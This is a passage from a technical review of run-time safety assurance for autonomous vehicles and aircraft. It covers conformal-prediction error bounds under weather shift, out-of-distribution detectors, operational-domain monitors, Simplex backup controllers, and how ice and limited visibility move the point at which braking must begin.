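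Conditional proofs can also reduce the testing needed. A snowstorm produces too few crashes to estimate a crash rate, but every encounter with a pedestrian or another vehicle tests the error bound that the proof assumes. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 independent encounters without a breach would show with 95% confidence that the bound fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The proof requires that the bound never fail, which this would still not establish.

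The car can check some assumptions as it drives. If a radar's distance error is at most 1 metre, and the camera and radar agree to within 1 metre, the camera's error can't exceed 2 metres. Grip is harder to monitor, because gentle cruising gives little information about how well the car could brake in an emergency.

The defence is weakest for conditions nobody has listed. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to identify the environmental factors that matter most for perception. If the experts leave out ice on the lens, engineers may measure every distance error with a clean lens, and the contract's error bound will be far too small for freezing rain.

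## Run-time error bounds and detectors of unfamiliar conditions

The braking proof needs a value for *ε*, the largest error the perception system may make. Conformal prediction derives such a value from measured errors and gives the probability that the next error will stay within it. That probability is valid only if new data resemble the measured data. Developers therefore add out-of-distribution detectors, run-time checks that flag inputs unlike those seen in training.

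### How conformal prediction sets an error bound

The method uses only a network's outputs, so it works for networks far too large for formal verifiers. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain it for engineers. For the pedestrian-braking car it has four steps:

1. Hold out some recorded encounters with pedestrians from training. These are the calibration data, and each needs a trustworthy measurement of the true distance.
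2. Run the network on each encounter and record a score, here the size of its distance error.
3. Sort the *K* scores from smallest to largest. Choose an allowed failure probability *α* and take the score at position (*K* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Attach this score to every new estimate as its error bound.

With 999 calibration points and a 5% allowance, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the bound is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 2 metres, then before each new encounter there is at least a 95% chance that the network's estimate will be within 2 metres of the true distance.

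To prove this, we add the new encounter's error, which is still unknown, to the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 arose in the same way, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. The proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

The error bound requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally probable. Independent samples from a single unchanging distribution meet this requirement, but consecutive frames from one drive do not, because they show almost the same scene. Summer errors followed by errors from a November storm also fail to meet it.

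The method also needs a minimum number of encounters, *K* ≥ (1 − *α*)/*α*. A 5% allowance requires at least 19 and a 0.1% allowance at least 999. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the bound is infinite. A manufacturer with ten recordings of flash floods therefore cannot get a finite bound for floods at the 5% allowance from those recordings alone.

### What the 95% refers to

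The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new encounters, so the true coverage (the share of new errors within the bound) may be higher or lower for any particular set. With 999 points, it is usually within 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% can add √(ln(1/0.05)/(2*K*)) to 1 − *α* before choosing the bound's position among the sorted errors. This moves the bound from the 950th to the 989th smallest error and gives the nested form of guarantee that Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommend.

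Averaging over weather is more dangerous. If 20 of the 999 calibration encounters took place in snow, a valid 95% bound could fail in all 20, because it may fail in up to 49 of the 999. The bound would then give no protection to a pedestrian in a snowstorm. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

If 5% of estimates can exceed an error bound, a car that makes ten estimates a second could exceed it every two seconds on average. Engineers can avoid this by scoring each episode by its largest error, but this widens the bound and leaves fewer calibration points. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in monitors that estimate safety margins from images. The monitors achieved the intended coverage on recorded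 Waymo driving data. The guarantee assumes that the calibration episodes and the new episode are exchangeable, so a monitor calibrated in fair weather has no guarantee in a storm.

### How much coverage a change of weather can cost

The loss depends on how far the new conditions differ from the old. The total-variation distance, *d*, measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive a simple limit on the loss:

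coverage in the new conditions ≥ 1 − *α* − *d*

A distance of 0.3 reduces a 95% guarantee to 65%, and a distance of 0.95 or more leaves no guarantee. Suppose the network's error almost never exceeds 3 metres on dry days, but ice on the camera window causes errors of about 6 metres in nearly every frame. The two sets of errors hardly overlap, so *d* is close to 1, and the dry-weather bound fails almost every time. In milder cases, actual coverage may be well above the guaranteed minimum. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general limit for calibration data that change over time. This limit can subtract up to twice the distance from the guarantee.

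Engineers can compare dry and snowy conditions using either the images or the errors. The images are so easy to tell apart that the distance between them is close to 1, which makes the formula useless. The errors may be much more alike, and Barber and colleagues stress that only the distance between errors matters for coverage. But to measure the errors in snow, engineers need recordings made in snow that include the true distances to pedestrians, which they lack.

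A test on real driving data shows that how different two conditions look is a poor guide to whether an error bound will carry over from one to the other. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes and forecasts each one by assuming constant speed and direction. The 90th-percentile error was almost the same in Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. But a bound calibrated on straight driving to cover 90% of cases covered only 66.9% of cases in which the vehicle was turning. The test did not compare different kinds of weather, where the effect would depend on how the weather changed the errors.

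### Repairs and the data they need

Weighting corrects for a change in how often known conditions occur. Each calibration point receives a weight equal to the frequency of its condition in the new setting divided by the frequency in the old. If rain makes up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of driving in a new city, each rainy point gets a weight of 5 and each dry point a weight of 0.56. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that the result is valid only if the weights are correct and the relation between input and answer stays the same. Ice on a lens can change that relation by shifting an outline, so that the same image corresponds to a different distance.

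Correia and Louizos learn the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions, which a fleet could collect without measuring any distances. They tested this mainly on image classification, including photographs with artificial fog. But weighting only changes how much each error in the calibration set counts, so if none of those errors exceeds 3 metres, it cannot produce a finite bound of 6 metres.

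Barber and colleagues instead fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent data more weight than old data. This helps when conditions drift slowly. If no calibration data resemble the new conditions, the possible loss of coverage stays small only if the weights are close to zero, which makes the error bound infinite.

Engineers can also widen the bound in advance to allow for a shift of limited size. By the formula above, they would use the 980th smallest error instead of the 950th to allow for a distance of up to 0.03. Beyond 0.05, the method fails because the position would be past the end of the list. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the idea to run-time checks of safety requirements, using a related measure of distance. Someone still has to justify the assumed limit on the shift.

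Group calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate bound for each kind of weather. This avoids averaging over weather if errors are exchangeable within each group and the car correctly identifies the current group.

Where recordings are scarce, engineers can generate calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) trains a generative model on a measurable quantity such as traffic density. The system observes the current density, generates matching data and calculates a new bound from them. The method kept a planner safe in a simulator of moving crowds. For weather, the quantity might be visibility, and any simulation gap in the generated data would carry over to the bound.

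#### Updating the bound while driving

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the failure allowance in response to the errors it observes. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use the rule

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the size of each adjustment. With *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.01, each breach lowers the allowance by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Six breaches in a row lower the allowance from 0.05 to below zero, and the bound becomes infinite.

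The share of breaches approaches 5% over time whatever the data, including data from a storm nobody has recorded. But with these values, the share over *T* steps can differ from 5% by up to 96/*T*, so it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point only after 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten steps a second. Many of the breaches can come in the first seconds of a storm, when the car most needs the bound.

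The rule also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. The system can check a forecast of another car's path by observing where the car goes, but it can check an estimate of the distance to a pedestrian only if a second sensor measures that distance, and the same ice may cover both sensors.

| Repair | What engineers need | With no recordings of freezing rain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from frequencies | Frequency of each input in old and new conditions | The weight requires division by zero |
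| Fixed weights | A judgement of which recordings resemble the new conditions | No recording deserves a high weight |
| Allowance for a limited shift | A justified limit on its size | Nothing supports the limit |
| Separate groups | Labelled data for each group and a weather label on the road | No finite bound |
| Generated data | A generator that reproduces the errors | Validity depends on the simulation |
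| Adaptive updating | The true answer soon after each prediction | The bound widens after failures |

Only the last two can respond to a condition for which there is no data, and neither provides a reliable error bound for the first pedestrian the car meets in that condition.

### Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, November 2026) reports a test of group calibration on real weather images. An object detector gives each box it proposes a confidence score and discards boxes below a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer objects but adds false alarms. The researchers left the detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and chose a threshold for each kind of weather.

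They used conformal risk control, a variant that limits an average loss instead of the probability of exceeding a bound. The loss for an image is the share of its labelled objects that the detector misses. With *n* calibration images and an average loss of *R*(*τ*) at threshold *τ*, the method picks the highest threshold for which

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) *R*(*τ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

For example, with 128 calibration images and a miss budget of 20%, the average loss on those images must be at most 19.4%. This guarantees that the expected loss on a new image from the same weather group is at most 20%.

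DAWN, a collection of real traffic images, supplied 889 frames with usable labels: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in sand and 203 in snow. The researchers randomly split each of these four groups into calibration and test halves 200 times. BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, supplied 8,090 frames, which they sorted into seven groups by weather and time of day.

| Test images | Origin of the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
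|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN fog | All DAWN weather together | 25.1% | Not given |
| DAWN, each condition | Same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K at night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| BDD100K at night | Same condition | Within 20% | 43–117 |

The common threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of the splits, so the averaging problem does occur. Separate thresholds solved it, but at night this meant accepting up to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive.

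A 20% miss rate is also far too high for braking, and lowering the detector's score threshold can't reduce it much. Between 11% and 18% of objects produced no matching box even at the minimum score, so a miss rate below that would require a better detector. The method needs a weather label while driving, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

The random splits also make the test easier than deployment because the calibration and test halves came from the same collection, even though the researchers kept near-duplicate images together. A deployed system may encounter fog denser than any in DAWN, and DAWN has no category for smoke or freezing rain.

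Because false alarms vary so much under a fixed limit on misses, Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set the trade-off directly by choosing *λ*, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability *p* of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − *p* expected false alarms, while dropping it adds *p* expected misses, which count as *λp* false alarms. The system should therefore keep the box when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *λ*), which is 9.1% for *λ* = 10. A separate model estimates *p* from the detector's outputs, so the rule does not require a weather label.

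The team fitted this model to 21,831 BDD100K frames. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real objects, so the model underestimated *p* there and would have discarded boxes worth keeping. The new rule does not yet guarantee any miss rate. The team plans to add a guarantee for each condition, which would again require calibration data and a label for each kind of weather.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

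An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score is too high. It can do this without identifying the weather conditions.

One common score is reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Because it learns only from the training images, it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Another score is feature distance. A network learns to map every training image to a point near a fixed centre, and the score is the squared distance between a new image's point and that centre.

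Conformal anomaly detection turns either score into a probability. The *p*-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. If 102 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its *p*-value is 0.05. An alarm triggered by every *p*-value below 0.05 would sound too often, because about 5% of ordinary images would set it off, or about one a second at 20 images a second.

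Detectors therefore combine several *p*-values. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses the formula

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *ε pₖ*^(*ε*−1) d*ε*

In this formula, *ε* is a variable of integration, not the car's error bound. The product runs over the latest *N* values. Ten *p*-values of 0.5 give an *M* of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million, so a run of strange images is easy to distinguish from a single strange image. The autoencoder version draws ten slightly different reconstructions of each image instead of waiting for ten images, then accumulates the evidence over time.

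#### A braking test in simulated rain

The same paper tested both scores on an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator. CARLA controls rain with a setting from 0 to 100, and the training images used settings from 0 to 20. The team ran 200 short drives towards a stopped car, and the rain rose above 20 in 92 of them. In one example, the network's distance error grew to nearly 11 metres and the car crashed.

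Both detectors raised an alarm in all 92 drives with heavy rain. Depending on their settings, they also raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108 drives. The average delay after the rain exceeded 20 was between 12 and 21 frames, in which a car at 97 km/h covers 16 to 28 metres.

These are good results for an easy version of the problem. The rain changed only the images, not how the tyres behaved. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so little else differed between them, and the team seems to have chosen the alarm settings using the same 200 drives. Even so, a speed-limit sign temporarily raised the autoencoder's score because the autoencoder could not rebuild the sign accurately.

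In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos addresses such distractions by weighting the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influence the network's output. He also reports a test on airport images from Boeing, in which the detector had trained on aircraft and ground vehicles and had to flag people as unfamiliar. Given a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one, it would rate the unfamiliar one as stranger about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is much weaker than the simulator result, and people are presumably easier to flag as unfamiliar than a thin film of ice.

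### Monitoring the stated limits in flight

An ODD monitor works more directly, comparing measured conditions with the written limits. EASA's guidance calls for checking both that inputs are within the permitted ranges and that they follow the expected distribution.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of both on a drone at an airfield in Germany. The drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad, and mannequins stood in for the people. The detector's ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team made 12 flights, some deliberately outside these limits, recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587.

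| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The monitor's limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones fairly well, although the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins inside them.

The team imitated a faulty camera on the last flight by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, colour saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the brightness values are) barely changed, but the share of pixels on an edge was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A monitor that checked only the first three properties would have missed a fault that a person would notice immediately, so the choice of properties matters as much as the thresholds.

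All the flights were in good weather. "Good weather" was one of the operating limits, but it had no numerical threshold and no instrument to enforce it. The tape blurred the whole image evenly, whereas ice can leave one part sharp and distort another. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot.

These tests provide no detection rate for natural snow, wildfire smoke or freezing rain. Combining an ODD monitor with an out-of-distribution detector still makes sense, because the monitor can enforce limits on quantities a vehicle measures reliably, such as height, and the detector might catch a condition missing from the ODD table.

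### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a detector flags 95% of frames in freezing rain and 1% of all other frames, and freezing rain affects 0.1% of frames. Out of 100,000 frames:

- 100 are in freezing rain, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them.

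Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A car cannot stop that often, and an operator who receives that many false warnings will soon ignore them.

Requiring several alarms in a row before responding removes isolated false alarms but not lasting ones. For example, an unusual lorry ahead may trigger an alarm in every frame for a minute. The requirement also delays the response to real danger.

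Outside information can help more. When freezing rain is forecast, the condition might affect 10% of frames instead of 0.1%, and 91% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. An operator could make the detector more sensitive when official alerts or roadside temperatures suggest ice, and less sensitive on a warm afternoon. This would not help with conditions that nobody forecasts.

Published tests rarely reveal the problem because they contain so many unfamiliar cases. In the simulated braking test, 46% of the drives had excessive rain. The best settings raised no false alarms in 108 ordinary drives, but by the 3/*n* rule, this is consistent with a false alarm in up to 2.8% of drives. One of those drives lasted seven seconds, and if the rest were about as long, the detector could still raise a false alarm as often as every four minutes.

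The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response. A slight reduction in speed costs much less than an emergency stop in traffic.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

More training data may not be enough for a detector to recognise unfamiliar conditions, because none of the data come from those conditions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector as the amount of data grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

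Learning to detect unfamiliar conditions from familiar data alone is provably impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. For example, clear ice on a road can look exactly like wet asphalt. The best decision about such an image depends on how often each surface produces it, which can't be learned from images of wet asphalt alone.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, learning is possible for detectors built from a standard type of neural network only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that this gives little assurance in practice.

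Fang and colleagues' more encouraging results apply to restricted problems. A detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. A whiteout may be such a case, but a thin film of ice probably isn't. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In their theory, unfamiliar data contain new kinds of object. Weather usually changes how known objects look, so the theorems apply to it only by analogy.

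Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such negative results are too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. The results require a single amount of training data to be enough for every possible case. Several become positive if the amount may depend on the case, which helps explain why detectors often succeed. This is less useful for certification, because an engineer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar condition looks like cannot tell how much data is enough for it.

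### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Lin and colleagues question whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to measure. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Many of these changes produced motions very unlike those in training, yet the network kept the pole upright. It performed well with different masses and less well with stronger gravity. A detector of unfamiliar motion would have raised alarms in the harmless cases too.

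The 2020 detectors showed the same weakness in a test with misleading lines painted on the road. They raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. Real snow can even make some tasks easier. In one case, it coated parked cars and made them more visible to lidar.

Conditions that look familiar can also be dangerous. A detector of unfamiliar conditions can miss clear ice because it looks like wet asphalt. Some dangers come from ordinary errors in familiar scenes, as when the drone's detector missed the mannequins within its ODD.

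Lin and colleagues propose a monitor that predicts danger directly. It forecasts the vehicle's path, calculates how close the vehicle will come to an obstacle and uses adaptive conformal prediction to allow for errors in the forecast. It also switches between several forecasting models and adds new ones as conditions change, which keeps the safety margins from growing too wide. In two case studies with racing cars, the monitor predicted most collisions in time, including in unfamiliar conditions. But the method assumes perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state and of every obstacle, and in a snowstorm the network may not detect the obstacle at all.

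A useful alarm would account for both how unusual conditions are and how they affect safety. Ruchkin, in *Confidently Safe Autonomy Under Anomalies*, describes the current link between the two as no more than "vague statistical correlation". His NSF-funded project, which runs until June 2028, aims to score anomalies in perception, vehicle motion and control separately, then use those scores to calculate how much confidence in safety remains. It will test the method on small racing cars and underwater vehicles. On an icy road, the vehicle-motion score could rise as soon as the car slowed less than expected under braking, even if every camera image looked normal.

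## Backup controllers and safe stopping

In the San Antonio flood, a Waymo car detected the water but kept driving. Detecting a danger helps only if the vehicle has a safe response to it. Engineers therefore often use run-time assurance, which pairs a learned controller with a simpler backup, such as a program that brakes to a standstill. A trusted monitor hands control to the backup early enough for it to prevent an accident.

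### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces it to software for process control. In the pedestrian-braking car, it would have four parts:

- The advanced controller drives the car in normal conditions. It may contain neural networks that nobody has managed to verify.
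- The baseline controller, or backup, does something simple, such as braking hard in a straight line. Engineers verify it before the car enters service.
- The monitor compares the car's position and speed, many times a second, with the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the backup, so a manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a main advantage but cautions that developers still need some confidence in the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, uses Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles that rely on large language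 and vision models.

Fighter aircraft already use run-time assurance, with a human pilot in the role of the learned controller. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

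### Which states the backup can recover from

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the vehicle in recoverable states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because no backup can prevent the crash.

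For a backup that brakes for a stationary pedestrian, the recoverable states are those with enough room to stop, as in the perception-contract proof. Here the deceleration is written as the friction coefficient times gravity, *μg*:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*μg*)

At 40 mph (64 km/h) on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 23 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the backup controller when the car is 20 metres from a pedestrian, the car brakes as hard as it can and still hits the pedestrian at 15 mph.

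The switch must therefore happen while the car is still inside the recoverable set, with some margin. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a suitable rule. Before each step, the monitor checks whether an accident would occur if the advanced controller stayed in charge for one more interval and the backup then took over. If so, the backup takes over now.

Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the worst thing the network can do is accelerate at 3 m/s². In one interval the car would travel 1.8 metres and gain enough speed to add 0.8 metres to its braking distance. The monitor must then switch to the backup controller at about 26 metres instead of 23. Measurement errors and slow brakes would require a larger margin.

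The recoverable set is harder to calculate when the vehicle can also steer or when traffic is moving around it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off. Engineers can calculate a fixed set in advance, which takes little computing power on the road but makes the backup intervene more often than necessary. If the vehicle instead calculates its reachable states as it drives, it can use a smaller margin but needs more computing power.

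A backup controller does not always need to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

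### The aviation standard and the taxiing tests

The standards organisation ASTM published an aviation version of this design, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. In the standard, the unverified part is called a "complex function" and is surrounded by monitors and backups. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance, and describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

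Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 edition to the taxiing aircraft in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimated the sideways position by conventional means. One used GPS, one detected lines in the camera image, and one added up measured accelerations. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data. The system then commanded normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

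The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks to provoke errors. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 4 p.m., and the monitors intervened to maintain safety. DARPA reports that in the live trial where the aircraft stopped when its camera feed was spoiled, the system also detected an obstacle and found a way around it. Neither account gives the number of runs or a failure rate.

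Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, added a check to an aircraft-taxiing network that rejects an image if the network's internal activity matches a pattern linked to large errors. The camera then takes another image, and the aircraft aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections. The network classified the heading correctly for 76% of the 9,125 images that passed the check, compared with 70% of all 11,108 test images. The check also lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway.

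The calculated probability of aborting was very small only because the model treats failures as independent. At an 18% failure rate, three independent failures in a row have a probability of 0.6%. But snow on the lens could spoil every image, and the aircraft would then abort almost at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no distribution shift.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested a detector and fallback controllers in a flight simulator. The detector had learned to recognize images that lead to the aircraft leaving the runway, and the fallbacks steered by GPS or slowed the aircraft down. The share of starting states that ended off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. In some of the remaining cases, the aircraft started too close to the edge to turn in time. The detector made most of its errors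 near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a late switch to the fallback matters most. The simulator varied the time of day and the cloud cover but not rain, snow or grip.

More recent tests have used real aircraft. In May 2025, Boeing demonstrated an automated taxi system on a Cessna Caravan in California as part of a project with the European aviation regulator (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). In August 2025, the drone company Shield AI let the autonomy software on a small aircraft plan a route into simulated terrain, and a separate ground-collision monitor intervened to prevent the impact (Shield AI, 2025). The Shield AI test exercised the handover well, but the monitor had an accurate map of the hazard, which a car in a snowstorm would lack.

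### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch can be rough on passengers and may interrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. A control barrier function replaces the switch with a limit that tightens gradually. Engineers define a function *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and require that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its margin. The allowed rate falls as the margin shrinks, so the margin never drops below zero.

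In the braking car, *h* is the distance to the pedestrian minus the braking distance. If *a* is the strongest deceleration the road allows, the rule requires the car to brake with at least

*a*(1 − *γh*/*v*)

At 40 mph with *γ* = 1 per second, the network controls the car without restriction while the margin exceeds 18 metres. The car must brake at half force when the margin is 9 metres and at full force when it is zero.

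Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their system blends the pilot's command with that of a backup, which makes a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = exp(−*βh*)

The constant *β* sets how close to the limit the aircraft must be before the backup begins to dominate. To find *h*, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over now, and takes the smallest margin along it. *λ* is nearly zero far from a limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to one at the limit, where the backup has full control.

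The team completed all 14 planned tests in five flights in September 2024. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, although it bobbed up and down near them while the pilot kept trying to cross them. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area, and the system kept the aircraft parallel to the area's boundary.

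The system capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the real actuators are more complicated than the model. The model also neglects wind. These errors were small in calm tests with a human pilot, but ice on a road is a much larger departure from modeled conditions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees are invalid when a real system departs significantly from its model.

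### How ice moves the switching point

The table shows what happens when a car travelling at 40 mph starts to brake 23 metres from a pedestrian. Engineers verified the car's backup controller for a dry road. The figures exclude reaction time.

| Surface (friction coefficient) | Braking distance from 40 mph | Impact speed if braking starts at 23 m | Highest speed for a stop within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
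| Dry road (0.7) | 23 m | No impact | 64 mph |
| Packed snow (0.3) | 54 m | 30 mph | 42 mph |
| Ice (0.1) | 163 m | 37 mph | 24 mph |

On ice, the monitor switches 140 metres too late. Every part of the system works as designed, but the car still hits the pedestrian at nearly its original speed. A control barrier function would fail in the same way because its formula also uses *a*.

Even with the correct friction value, the monitor can act too late if the car can't detect far enough ahead. If falling snow limits the car's view to 60 metres and it brakes as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, it still hits the pedestrian at 32 mph. The car was already in an unrecoverable state before it could detect the pedestrian. To prevent this, the monitor has to assume that a pedestrian may be standing just out of view, which limits the speed to √(2*μgs*), where *s* is the distance the car can reliably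 observe. For 60 metres on ice, that is 24 mph.

Simulated tests can miss the effect of weather on braking. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes an emergency-braking experiment in which rain changed the images but not the road friction. The car approached a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead at 90 to 100 km/h. Stopping in that distance requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.32 at 90 km/h and 0.39 at 100 km/h. On packed snow, the car would have crashed even with a perfect detector.

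The model of other traffic can be wrong as well. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) predicts where a nearby vehicle could go by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction for a short time. That assumption is wrong for a car sliding sideways across an icy junction, because its speed and direction are both changing.

#### Estimating friction

If the car could measure grip, its monitor could move the switching point, but gentle driving reveals little about grip. Braking at 1 m/s² without slipping shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.1.

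However, the monitor only needs to establish a minimum value for the coefficient, which is 0.27 at 40 mph with 60 metres of view. Braking briefly at 2.7 m/s² would show this, but passengers would notice, and repeating it every few seconds could surprise the driver behind. The result also applies only to the road under the car, and the next bridge may be frozen. Temperature readings and warnings from cars ahead could help detect ice ahead of time.

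Waymo says its cars already respond to low grip. Anyone making a safety argument would also need to know how often the cars overestimate grip and how long they take to notice a change.

#### Slowing down early

Slowing down reduces the need to estimate friction, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter on any surface. Cofer gives another reason for the taxiing system's "slow" command. It allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' outputs to become more certain, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway.

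The car has to slow down before it reaches the ice. Slowing from 40 to 24 mph takes 15 metres on the dry road, but 103 metres and about seven seconds on ice. This favours triggering the slowdown based on forecasts, road temperatures and falling visibility, instead of waiting for the tyres to slip.

The physics of slowing down is well established, and the taxiing demonstration showed that a monitor can command it. There is less evidence on how much a real fleet should slow down in light snow, when other drivers may not slow down and a very slow car can become a hazard.

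### Backups that rely on the same sensors

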